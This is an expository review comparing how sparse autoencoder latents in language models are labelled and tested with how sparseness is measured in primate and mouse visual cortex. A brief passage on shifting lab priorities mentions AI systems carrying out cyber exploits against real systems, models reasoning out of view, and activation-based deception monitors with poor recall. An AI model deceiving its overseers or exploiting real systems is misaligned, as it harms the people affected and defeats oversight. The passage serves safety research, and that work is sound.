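Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly with two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, the list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. The list has 512 numbers in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. They scored the latents with a procedure OpenAI researchers had published earlier that year. A language model writes a description of a latent based on passages that activate it, then uses the description to predict the latent's activity on other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activity.

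Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 latents, along with 150 each of the model's own dimensions, random directions, PCA components and ICA components. The latents had much higher average scores in the early layers. By layer 4 they scored only about as well as the ICA components, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage. One possible reason is that late latents are often easiest to explain by their effect on the output, which the labelling model was not shown.

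Individual latents had modest scores. The first five in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The highest-scoring latent was described as active for "the number '5'" and, more weakly, for personal names and some nouns, so it does not obviously have one meaning. The score measures how well a description predicts activity, and a description that lists two unrelated meanings can predict it quite well.

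Bricken and colleagues studied their one-layer model with 512 neurons, concentrating on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. They divided the activity of each latent and neuron into 11 equal intervals between zero and its maximum. Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, then scored 412 of these intervals, from 162 latents and neurons, for interpretability on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were latents and which were neurons. The median interval from a latent scored 12, which meant a confident and consistent interpretation, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant Jermyn could not form any hypothesis.

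They also had the language model Claude label the units and predict their activity, and its predictions were significantly better for latents than for neurons. In another test, Claude was given only a unit's label and had to pick which tokens the unit makes more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where chance is 50%. Although these scores are modest, the test is informative because the SAE's training did not use the model's output.

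These comparisons leave out 168 latents that were never active on 100 million examples and 292 that were active on fewer than one in a million, together about 11% of the dictionary. The dictionary also missed some of what the layer does. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's predictions worsened 21% as much as they would have if the layer had output nothing. A dictionary of 131,072 latents reduced this to 5.5%.

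In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, and OpenAI researchers scaled it to GPT-4. Dictionaries for models of this size are too large to label by hand.

### How researchers label and score latents now

Detection scoring is a common method in 2025 and 2026 for testing labels. A language model writes a label for a latent, and a judge, also a language model, uses the label to predict which of a set of new passages activate the latent. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used 100 passages that activated the latent and 100 that did not, so guessing would score about 0.5. Their labels, for dictionaries of about 32,000 latents, averaged 0.72, and a quarter scored above 0.8.

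Researchers now usually report a label score alongside other measures. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) calls SAEBench the standard benchmark. SAEBench combines a label score, AutoInterp, with measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructs its input, whether single latents can identify concepts chosen in advance, and what happens when researchers switch latents off.

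These measures can disagree. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on small subsets of the available activations, chosen either at random or so that each new activation was as far as possible from those already selected. The second method tends to select unusually large activations. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, activations in the smallest subset chosen this way were on average 29% larger than normal. Across all their models and subset sizes, this biased selection gave better AutoInterp scores than random selection in 79% of comparisons, but worse reconstruction. So a dictionary with more convincing labels can describe the model's ordinary activity less accurately. Some random baselines also get good labels, which is the concern behind *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

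### What a test of monosemanticity must include

To show that a latent responds to one concept only, a researcher has to test whether the concept is usually present when the latent fires, which Bricken and colleagues call specificity. A researcher who also claims that the latent is the model's representation of that concept has to test sensitivity, which is whether the latent usually fires when the concept is present. Statisticians call these two quantities precision and recall. (In medicine, "specificity" means the share of healthy people who test negative. The equivalent here is close to 100% for any latent that rarely fires, so it is nearly useless for rare concepts.)

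Bricken and colleagues' study of a latent for Arabic script is the most careful early example. They could identify Arabic script from its character codes, without relying on the latent. Arabic made up 0.13% of all tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. This share was 25% where the latent was barely active and 98% where its activity was above 5. A label based on the strongest examples would therefore look more accurate than it is.

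The latent also missed some Arabic text. For instance, it stayed silent on several cases of the prefix "al-", where a different latent fired. The correlation between the latent's activity and the presence of Arabic script was 0.74. For a rare concept and a latent that is simply on or off, the correlation is roughly

$$r \approx \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$$

With a precision of 0.81, a correlation of 0.74 would mean a recall of about 68%, though this is only a rough estimate because the real latent has graded activity. Bricken and colleagues said they had picked this latent and a few others because they were easy to test, and the typical latent might well do worse.

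Tests that concentrate on active examples are bad at detecting low recall. Suppose that a latent has the label "French text", and that a researcher checks it on a million tokens, of which 10,000 are French:

| | French | Not French | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Latent active | 2,400 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Latent silent | 7,600 | 989,400 | 997,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Suppose also that the 100 strongest activations are all on French. Someone who reads only those will think the label is perfect. Over the latent's whole range, precision is still a respectable 80%, but recall is only 24%, so the latent misses about three-quarters of the French. The overall accuracy of 99.2% doesn't reveal this, since a latent that never fired would get 99.0%.

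The problem would barely lower a detection score. Suppose each passage is a single token and the judge recognises French perfectly. Of 100 random tokens on which the latent is active, 80 are French, so the judge gets 80 right. Of 100 random tokens on which it is silent, fewer than one on average is French, so the judge gets about 99 right. The score is therefore about 0.896, compared with 0.900 for a latent with the same precision that fired on every French token. The fix is to collect French text without reference to the latent and count how often the latent fires on it.

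This fix depends on having a good definition of the concept. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits, but it had a correlation of only 0.38 with their test for such strings. They attributed most of the low correlation to the test, which also counted hexadecimal strings that a separate latent handles. Their DNA latent fired on sequences containing spaces, which their DNA test had missed. When a latent and a definition disagree, either could be wrong, but if a researcher keeps adjusting the definition until it fits the latent, the comparison no longer tests the label.

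The treatment of weak activations also affects the comparison with neurons. In the 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for polysemantic neurons. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the two directions of a neuron's activity, counted separately) have one main job, and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. The percentage depends on how weak an activation the audit includes and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines.

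If estimates like this hold up, the 2023 contrast between latents and neurons is weaker evidence about current models than many people assumed. The estimates would also make the comparison with cortex more direct, since a neuron, unlike a latent, exists before the researcher chooses a dictionary. However, more latents would presumably also meet Cammarata's more generous standard for having one job, so the estimates do not establish that neurons are the better units.

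### Absorption and splitting

Feature absorption is a failure of sensitivity that the SAE's loss encourages. Paulo and Belrose describe an example from David Chanin and colleagues in which a dictionary has a general latent for words that start with L and a specific latent for the token "lion". The general latent may then fail to activate on "lion".

A small calculation shows why. Suppose the model represents "starts with L" by a direction $\mathbf{g}$ and "lion" by a direction $\mathbf{h}$, both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation is $\mathbf{g}$ for other L words and $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{h}$ for "lion". If the SAE has one latent for each direction, both are active at strength 1 on "lion", so the activity penalty is $2\lambda$. If the second latent instead has the decoder direction $(\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{h})/\sqrt{2}$, it can reconstruct "lion" without the first latent at strength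 $\sqrt{2}$, which reduces the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$.

The general latent can keep its decoder direction $\mathbf{g}$ while its encoder detects $\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{h}$, which gives 1 for other L words and 0 for "lion". Both versions reconstruct the input exactly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favors it. The label "starts with L" is still correct every time the latent fires, so inspecting its active examples would not reveal that it misses "lion". A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but it has a similar incentive because absorption uses one active latent instead of two. This incentive is built into the objective, so more data should not be expected to remove it, and Ghosh and colleagues found that more data did not consistently reduce absorption.

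Cunningham and colleagues had used the same direction for encoding and decoding, which rules out this exact arrangement. But their apostrophe latent had a similar gap. It fired almost only on apostrophes, mostly those before an "s", and other latents covered the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't".

In feature splitting, several latents in a larger dictionary divide up the inputs that activate a single latent in a smaller one. With 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of base64 strings. With 4,096, they found three. One fired preferentially on letters and another on digits. The third had no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it responded to base64 strings that encode readable text. With 16,384 latents, they found many more for base64.

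Splitting is not always an error, since in this case it led the researchers to a distinction in the model that they had not thought of. But the number of latents for a concept depends on the size of the dictionary. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. None of them is the model's representation of "the", even if each has a precise label. As the detail increased, some latents merged while others split, so they did not form a simple branching tree.

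Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries summarise this set. That would explain why dictionaries of several sizes all give sensible latents. But the conjecture is hard to refute, because a latent that looks too broad might split in a larger dictionary, and one that looks too narrow might be a true feature.

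### Labels assigned after the fact

A sparse coding model trained on photographs could turn out not to match V1. Ringach found such a mismatch, with fewer blob-shaped receptive fields in the model than in V1.

After an SAE is trained, a labeller looks for a description that fits each latent and can use any phrase in the language. Testing labels on new text guards against ones that fit only the original examples, but a failed test is mostly evidence against the label, and researchers usually respond by writing a better one. There is also no equivalent of the missing blobs, because without an independent list of the model's features, well-labelled latents don't show what the dictionary left out.

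Some tests do fix the concept first. In SAEBench's sparse probing, as Ghosh and colleagues use it, researchers choose a concept and then measure how well the single best latent identifies it. Bricken and colleagues' test for Arabic script also did not depend on the latent. However, these concepts are ones that people find easy to define, and the model may divide up text differently.

*Towards Monosemanticity* compares its latents with those from a second transformer, which was trained from a different random start and given its own dictionary. This is the paper's closest equivalent to an independent recording. For the Arabic, DNA, base64 and Hebrew latents, the most similar latents in the second dictionary had activity correlations of 0.91, 0.92, 0.85 and 0.92. These matches are good evidence that the four latents are not accidents of one training run. But both models learned from the same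 text, so the matches may partly reflect the text. Even a transformer with shuffled weights yielded some latents for single words. The latents' effects on output are better evidence that the model uses them. For example, forcing the Arabic latent on changes what the model writes.

### Agreement across seeds and dictionary sizes

If SAEs recover a fixed set of features, two SAEs trained on the same model should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same Pythia-160M activations, in the same order. Only the random seed that set the initial weights differed.

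Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers used an algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other, maximizing the average similarity. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a similarity near 0, so 0.7 is far above chance. But it corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so shared latents can still point in noticeably different directions.

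Only 42% of the latents were shared between SAEs, compared with 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs had 131,000 latents. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each SAE had no match in any of the other eight. The shared fraction was smaller for larger dictionaries and grew with longer training. ReLU SAEs were more consistent than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had reported that over 90% of latents were shared, though with smaller dictionaries.

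Latents that appeared in more of the SAEs had better labels on average, but many unmatched latents had good labels too. One unmatched latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to word fragments, often in foreign languages. A good label therefore does not show that another run would find the same latent, and any one SAE misses many latents that a person would find meaningful.

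Ghosh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by varying the amount of training data. They compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was often close to the reference even with the smallest amounts. But for one TopK variant on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents met the same standard for a shared latent at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, the figures were 28% and 47%. Encoder-based and decoder-based pairing gave the same partner much more often, for 67% of the TopK variant's latents even at 5 million tokens. But this agreement alone is weak evidence that two latents represent the same feature, since in one such pair the first responded to medical topics and the second to mathematical expressions and code.

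Even these figures may overstate the agreement between runs with different seeds. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same index in both SAEs. That is very unlikely to happen by chance among at least 16,384 latents, so the SAEs probably started from the same initial weights.

Researchers disagree about what the instability means. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data converges to the same dictionary as one trained on all of it as the data grow. Two of these conditions are that training gets close to the best possible solution and that all the best solutions contain the same directions. Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to a failure of the first condition, because the loss has many local optima in which training can get stuck. Better training might then solve the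 problem, but it won't if the second condition fails.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. As Ghosh and colleagues summarise it, Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they fall within small regions of activation space that do recur from run to run. For instance, two SAEs might cover the same three-dimensional region with differently rotated sets of directions. The region would then be a real property of the activations, but the individual latents and their labels would be partly arbitrary.

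Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find a unique and complete list of features that cannot be divided further. They moved latents between SAEs of different sizes, a technique they call stitching, and concluded that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. Many latents of a large SAE were combinations of latents from a smaller one, so they can be divided further. The absorbed "lion" latent above would be a simple case, since its decoder direction is the sum of two others. This counts against the idea that dictionaries approach the true features as they grow. Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers either look for other ways to find canonical units or choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

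Another response is to make consistency a goal of training. Paulo and Belrose cite 2024 work by Luke Marks and colleagues, who improved TopK SAEs by training two with different seeds and forcing them to align. This is sensible if researchers want to treat single latents as scientific objects, because others must then be able to find the same ones. But once training rewards agreement between two SAEs, their agreement is no longer evidence that the latents are real, just as a low L0 is not evidence that the model is sparse. Researchers could test this more fairly by training several such pairs separately and comparing latents across pairs. Even consistent latents could be wrong. PCA, for example, gives essentially the same patterns every time on the same photographs, and most of them are wrong for V1.

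### Changing priorities

Some newer methods don't use latents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and a second copy to rebuild the vector from the description. This avoids having to decide which latents are the right ones, but training still rewards descriptions for allowing accurate reconstruction, whether or not they are true, so the researchers checked their case studies with other methods.

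The large laboratories now also focus less on complete decompositions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems that bear directly on AI safety. Anthropic's team, which had published *Towards Monosemanticity*, described a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey writes that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems.

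In Lindsey's view, this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's activations directly. So does the need to investigate cases in which AI systems have misbehaved, such as cyber exploits against real systems, because these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. This change of priorities makes sensitivity more important, though it does not invalidate the 2023 results. A researcher exploring a model can still learn something from a latent that fires on only a quarter of the relevant cases, but a deception monitor with the same recall would miss three-quarters of the deception it was meant to detect.

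## Measurements of sparse activity in visual cortex

The simplest claim about a sparse code in cortex is that few neurons respond to any one image, and physiologists can test it without a model of what the neurons represent. They show an animal many images, record how strongly each neuron responds to each one, and summarise how unevenly the responses are spread. But they compute that summary in several ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same recording.

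### Measures of sparseness

The most common measure originated with Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls. In 2000, Vinje and Gallant, in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, rescaled it to run from 0 to 1:

$$S_{\mathrm{TR}} = \frac{1-\left(\sum_i r_i/n\right)^2\big/\left(\sum_i r_i^2/n\right)}{1-1/n}$$

For lifetime sparseness, $r_i$ is one neuron's response to image $i$ out of $n$ images. For population sparseness, $r_i$ is the response of neuron $i$ out of $n$ neurons to a single image. The measure is 0 when all the responses are equal and 1 when only one of them is above zero. It is 0.5 when the responses follow an exponential distribution, in which weak responses are common and stronger ones are steadily rarer.

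In *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (2009), Berkes, White and Fiser also used a more direct measure, activity sparseness. It is $1-n_t/N$, where $n_t$ is the number of neurons whose activity is above some threshold at time $t$ and $N$ is the number of neurons recorded.

Other measures describe the shape of the response distribution. Kurtosis depends mostly on how heavy the tails are. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, compute it as

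$$K = \frac{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^4}{(N-1)\,s^4}-3$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean response and $s$ the standard deviation. Subtracting 3 gives a normal distribution a value of zero. Skewness, the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by $s^3$, measures how lopsided the distribution is. It is large when a neuron has a few very strong responses and many weak ones.

Suppose that one of ten neurons fires at 10 spikes per second and the other nine fire at 1. The mean is 1.9 and the mean square is 10.9, so $S_{\mathrm{TR}} = (1-3.61/10.9)/0.9 \approx 0.74$. If every neuron now fires 5 spikes per second faster, the mean is 6.9, the mean square is 54.9 and $S_{\mathrm{TR}}$ drops to about 0.15. The other measures react differently:

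| Measure | One neuron at 10, nine at 1 | One neuron at 15, nine at 6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Treves–Rolls | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Activity sparseness, threshold at 5 spikes per second | 0.9 | 0 |
| Activity sparseness, threshold one standard deviation above the mean | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Kurtosis | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Skewness | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The right answer depends on why one cares about sparseness. The second pattern uses 3.6 times as many spikes, so it is much less sparse for the energy argument. Berkes and colleagues defend the Treves–Rolls measure partly for this reason. Much less has changed for a later neuron that has to pick out the active cell, because one neuron still fires 9 spikes per second faster than the others. Subtracting the baseline of 1 spike per second from the first pattern raises its Treves–Rolls value from 0.74 to 1. A recording method that measures only changes from baseline will therefore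 tend to make cortex look sparser than one that counts every spike.

Kurtosis is unaffected by the baseline but depends on the number of neurons sampled. With ten neurons, its maximum under the formula above is 4.3, however sparse the code is, while with 66 neurons the limit is about 60. In V1 recordings that Lehky and colleagues reanalysed, kurtosis for natural images was about 3.0 with 66 neurons and −0.6 with populations of ten.

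### Lifetime and population sparseness

A code can have high population sparseness and no lifetime sparseness, or the reverse. If one of ten neurons fires at 10 spikes per second for every image and the other nine always fire at 1, population sparseness is 0.74 for each image. But lifetime sparseness is zero because no neuron's response changes, so the activity carries no information about the image. If all ten neurons fire at 10 spikes per second for one image and at 1 for nine others, each neuron has a lifetime sparseness of 0.74, but population sparseness is zero for every image. The two measures agree on average when neurons respond independently, but the responses of real neurons are not independent.

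The difference between single-cell and population sparseness matters because the theory is mostly about populations, whereas an experimenter with one electrode measures one cell at a time. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) point out that earlier studies seemed to treat the two as interchangeable. The two differed in their large sample from monkey inferotemporal cortex, a later visual area.

### Larger images and sparser responses

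Vinje and Gallant recorded from 61 V1 neurons in two awake macaques. Each monkey kept its eyes still while a movie simulated the input the neuron would receive if the animal were looking around a photograph. The smallest movies covered only the neuron's classical receptive field, the area where a stimulus alone can make the neuron fire, and the largest were four times as wide.

Mean lifetime sparseness was 0.41 for the smallest movies, and 0.52, 0.61 and 0.62 for movies two, three and four times as wide. In one cell, sparseness rose from 0.16 to 0.53. Stimulating the area around the receptive field therefore makes responses more selective, mostly by suppressing them. In 2002, the same researchers reported that larger movies also increase the information each spike carries.

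Part of the absolute sparseness value may come from noise. Vinje and Gallant calculated sparseness from movie frames of 13.8 milliseconds, so a cell that fires at 10 spikes per second produces a spike in only about one frame in seven. If such a cell fired at random, regardless of the images, its average response over 20 presentations (the number shown for their example cell) would still vary enough between frames to give a sparseness of about 0.27. At 5 spikes per second, it would be 0.42. Suppression could therefore raise measured sparseness just by lowering the firing rate.

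Vinje and Gallant also averaged the responses within each simulated fixation, which lasted about 350 milliseconds. This should remove most of the noise, but it also hides real changes during a fixation, such as the burst of firing just after an eye movement. The means for the four movie sizes fell to 0.23, 0.34, 0.42 and 0.45. The increase with movie size is therefore probably real, but the choice of time window affects the values about as much as the surround does.

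Their evidence for sparse activity across the population is weaker. They pooled the responses of all cells to all frames into one distribution, and its kurtosis rose from 4.1 to 10.2 as the movies got larger. But pooling mixes differences between cells with differences between images, so the kurtosis doesn't directly measure how many cells respond to one image.

Tolhurst, Smyth and Thompson (2009), in *The Sparseness of Neuronal Responses in Ferret Primary Visual Cortex*, also found that variability exaggerates measured sparseness. They flashed natural scenes to anaesthetised ferrets and recorded from 89 neurons. Twelve neurons responded to fewer than 5% of the images, but half responded to more than 25%. Tolhurst and colleagues concluded that the responses did not fit the description of a sparse code at its most useful, in which a neuron fires rarely but responds reliably when its feature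 appears.

Sparseness also depends on how the animal views the image. Ito, Joana and colleagues (2022), in *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1*, recorded 217 units from two macaques, first when an image appeared and then while the animal looked around it freely. Of these units, 116 responded significantly to the image's appearance and 187 to the start of fixations during free viewing. Lifetime sparseness was significantly higher during free viewing, but only in the upper layers. More cells can therefore respond even as some of them become more selective.

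### Imaging whole populations

Two-photon calcium imaging measures population sparseness much more directly. Researchers make neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the cell fires. A laser microscope measures the brightness of hundreds of neighbouring cells at once, including many that an electrode would probably miss.

In *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes* (2018), Tang, Zhang and colleagues showed 2,250 natural images to two awake macaques. They recorded from 1,225 neurons in one animal and 982 in the other, all in layer 2, near the surface of V1. They counted a response as strong if it was more than half of the cell's maximum across the images. On average, 6 cells (0.49%) responded strongly to each image in the first animal and about 4 (0.42%) in the second.

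Tang and colleagues described this as ten times sparser than earlier measurements had implied, but the fraction of responses that meet their criterion depends on the number of images. If a neuron's responses follow an exponential distribution, on average about 9% of them will exceed half of the neuron's maximum with 100 images, but only about 2% will with 2,250, because the maximum is usually higher when more images are shown. The neuron's Treves–Rolls value is about 0.5 in both cases. By the half-maximum criterion, the macaque cells were still about four times as selective as this neuron would be with 2,250 images, but the 0.5% figure alone makes the result look more dramatic than it is.

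They also reported that the average cell responded strongly to 0.49% of the images in one animal and 0.41% in the other, and took the match with the population figures as evidence that lifetime and population sparseness are comparable. However, the averages have to match, whatever the neurons do. If a table has a row for each cell, a column for each image, and a tick wherever the response exceeds half of that cell's maximum, the average share of ticks per row and the average share per column both equal the share of ticks in the whole table. The distributions around those averages could still differ.

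The result also depends on which cells are sampled and how their responses are measured. Tang and colleagues' sample contained cells that responded significantly to at least some natural images, so it may leave out cells that stayed silent throughout. They measured each response as a change in brightness relative to the brightness before the image appeared, which mostly removes steady background firing. In the example above, subtracting the baseline in this way raised the Treves–Rolls value to 1.

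Tang and colleagues trained a decoder to identify which of the 2,250 images the animal had seen, to test whether the few strong responses carry most of the information. With all the responses, it was right 54% of the time for one animal and 38% for the other, where chance is 0.04%. With only the strongest 0.5% of responses to each image, it was right 28% and 21% of the time. These few responses carry a lot of information, but weaker ones also matter, since the decoder reached 99% of its full accuracy only with the strongest 30–40% of responses.

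Yoshida and Ohki (2020), in *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons*, found a similar pattern in mice. Their main data came from 24 imaging areas in 14 anaesthetised animals, with a median of 560 V1 cells per area. Although 85% of cells responded to some of the 200 images, only 2.5% responded to each image. Two images shared about 5% of their responsive cells. A moving grating activated 12.5% of cells per direction, five times the share activated by a natural image. Vinje and Gallant, however, had found no significant difference in sparseness between natural movies and rapid sequences of gratings.

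Yoshida and Ohki also report a population sparseness of 0.36. The value can be this low even if only 2.5% of cells respond, because weak responses affect the Treves–Rolls measure even when they fail a test of significance. For example, if 25 of 1,000 cells respond at a strength of 6.5 and the other 975 at a nonsignificant strength of 1, the share of responsive cells is 2.5% and $S_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is 0.36. The same activity could therefore be called extremely sparse based on the share of responsive cells, or less sparse than an exponential distribution based on $S_{\mathrm{TR}}$.

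When Yoshida and Ohki reconstructed images from neural activity, they needed only a small number of highly responsive cells, and adding the rest made the reconstruction slightly worse. They suggest that later neurons should collect signals only from the highly responsive cells. This doesn't quite follow, because a decoder trained on a limited number of images can get worse when it receives more inputs, even if those inputs carry useful information. With unlimited training data, the best linear decoder could give zero weight to any unhelpful cells. Tang and colleagues' results, in a different species and with a different task, also count against discarding the weaker responses.

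### Sparse activity in the same neurons

Sparse activity is not much use if the same few neurons are active for every image. Lehky and colleagues therefore calculated a pseudosparseness index. They correlated the responses of all recorded neurons to one image with their responses to another, then averaged the correlations over all pairs of images. The index is 0 if each image activates an unrelated set of neurons and 1 if the pattern across neurons is identical for every image, though kurtosis may be the same in both cases.

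Lehky and colleagues applied the index to existing recordings from macaque V1 and six other cortical areas, and every value was between 0.59 and 0.98. In one monkey, with 66 recorded V1 neurons, the index was 0.78 for both gratings and natural images. In a second, with 44 recorded neurons, it was 0.59 for gratings and 0.67 for natural images. They attributed the high values mainly to differences in spontaneous firing between neurons, since a neuron that fires a lot without a stimulus also tends to fire a lot with one.

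If each neuron's response is a fixed average rate plus an independent part that changes with the image, the index is roughly the share of the variation between neurons that comes from the fixed rates. A value of 0.78 then means that about 22% comes from differences between images. The average rates of the 66 neurons under gratings and under natural images had a correlation of 0.987, which supports this reading.

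Pseudosparseness is a serious problem for treating the kurtosis of raw firing rates as evidence of efficient coding, since much of that kurtosis may reflect which cells always fire at high rates. But fixed rates carry no information about the image, and a later neuron could learn to discount them. The part of the response that changes could still be sparse, which the index does not measure. Tang and colleagues compared each cell with its own maximum and removed steady firing, so their results can be right even if the raw rates are highly pseudosparse.

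### Cells with a preferred feature and a suppressive one

Subtracting the baseline is harmless only if the baseline just indicates the absence of a signal. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that for many neurons it indicates more than that. The team recorded 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, a later area that responds to more complex shapes, textures and colours. They used two awake macaques for each area.

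An animal can view only a limited number of images, so researchers trained neural networks to predict each neuron's responses. They kept the 443 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons for which the predictions correlated at more than 0.4 with the average recorded responses to new images. They then used the networks to predict each neuron's responses to 1.2 million photographs and calculated the skewness of the predicted responses.

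In both areas, neurons ranged continuously from those that responded strongly to very few images to those whose activity varied smoothly across most of them, with no gap between sparse neurons and the others. Karantzas and colleagues put the boundary at a skewness of 2.0, the value for an exponential distribution, mainly for convenience. By that standard, 315 of the V1 neurons (71%) and 168 of the V4 neurons (82%) were non-sparse. The correlation between skewness calculated from the predictions and skewness calculated from the recorded responses was 0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4, so the values for single neurons are approximate.

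Non-sparse neurons tended to have higher baseline firing rates. A likely reason is that a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero spikes. A neuron that is almost silent at rest can signal only by firing more, while one that normally fires at a moderate rate can signal by firing more or less. The arithmetic effect that lowered the Treves–Rolls value in the ten-neuron example doesn't explain the difference, because adding a constant to every response leaves skewness unchanged.

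Many of the non-sparse neurons appeared to fire above their baseline for some features and below it for others. Karantzas and colleagues ranked photographs by each neuron's predicted response. The ten highest-ranked images resembled one another, as expected, but so did the ten lowest-ranked. A V1 neuron, for example, might be excited by edges at one angle and suppressed by another specific angle, spacing or texture. In V4, the features that suppressed firing included particular contours, textures and combinations of colours.

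The researchers checked the predictions against recordings. Non-sparse neurons usually fired below baseline when shown the test image with the lowest predicted response. In simulations, an ideal simple cell responded least to its preferred stripes with light and dark shifted, and an ideal complex cell had no consistent least-preferred pattern. Neither result matches what the researchers found in the real neurons.

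The activity of non-sparse V4 neurons also varied gradually between the two extremes. Karantzas and colleagues placed 200,000 images on a plane according to how similar each was to a neuron's most and least activating images. Position on this plane explained on average 23% of the variation in predicted activity for non-sparse neurons and 13% for sparse ones. When they replaced both reference images with random ones, it explained only 4% and 2%. Replacing only the least activating image made the prediction worse for non-sparse neurons but barely changed it for sparse ones. They also found neurons with both a preferred and a suppressive feature in mouse V1 and neighbouring visual areas.

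These results make it hard to describe V1 and V4 as populations of detectors that stay silent until their preferred feature appears. The exact proportions are less certain. Electrodes tend to miss quiet neurons, so 71% probably overstates the share of non-sparse cells in V1. The filter on prediction quality removed almost half of the V4 neurons, though skewness was only weakly related to how well the network predicted a neuron's responses. Karantzas and colleagues matched the images for overall contrast but could not completely rule out that differences in contrast explain some of the suppression.

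The non-sparse neurons could still be consistent with the 1996 sparse coding model. The weights in that model can be positive or negative, and their distribution has a sharp peak at zero and two heavy tails. This distribution is very sparse as measured by kurtosis, but if it is symmetrical, its skewness is zero, so the skewness cut-off of 2.0 would classify the model's own units as non-sparse. A neuron could represent these weights by firing above its baseline for positive values and below it for negative ones. Skewness cannot distinguish such a neuron from one that responds moderately to everything.

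The match with the model is incomplete, though, because a negative weight in the 1996 model represents the same pattern with light and dark reversed. The suppressive features that Karantzas and colleagues found often differed from the preferred one in other ways. They suggest that using both excitation and suppression may let a population encode more features with fewer neurons. If so, a neuron could be highly selective without firing sparsely or representing only one feature, but it would need extra spikes to maintain its baseline.

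### What counts as sparse

The recordings are hard to compare because researchers measure sparseness differently. Tang and colleagues define a strong response as half of a cell's maximum. Yoshida and Ohki require a response to be statistically significant and above a minimum size. Karantzas and colleagues do not count responses at all. Tolhurst (2006) wrote in *Is the code in ferret V1 a 'sparse code'?* that it has been difficult to specify what a sparse code would look like.

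A common threshold would make the studies easier to compare, but it would not show whether cortex is optimised for sparseness. To judge that, we would need to know how sparse an optimal code would be, and Zylberberg and colleagues saw no obvious absolute standard. Any neuron that prefers some images to others will have some lifetime sparseness. High values could therefore be a side effect of selectivity, as Berkes and colleagues note.

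The exponential distribution, with a Treves–Rolls value of 0.5 and a skewness of 2, is an obvious candidate for the standard, but it maximises information for a given average firing rate rather than sparseness. Responses in macaque V1, V2 and V4 are roughly exponentially distributed, which fits a code that transmits as much information as its energy supply allows. A code optimised purely for sparseness should produce responses with heavier tails.

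Energy use might provide another standard. Tang and colleagues found that 0.5% of cells responded above half their maximum, which they consider consistent with energy-based estimates that fewer than 1% of neurons can be substantially active at once. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the estimates concern spikes per second, and half of a cell's maximum could be a high or a low firing rate. Firing rates in macaque visual cortex during a demanding task are also higher than metabolic estimates predict.

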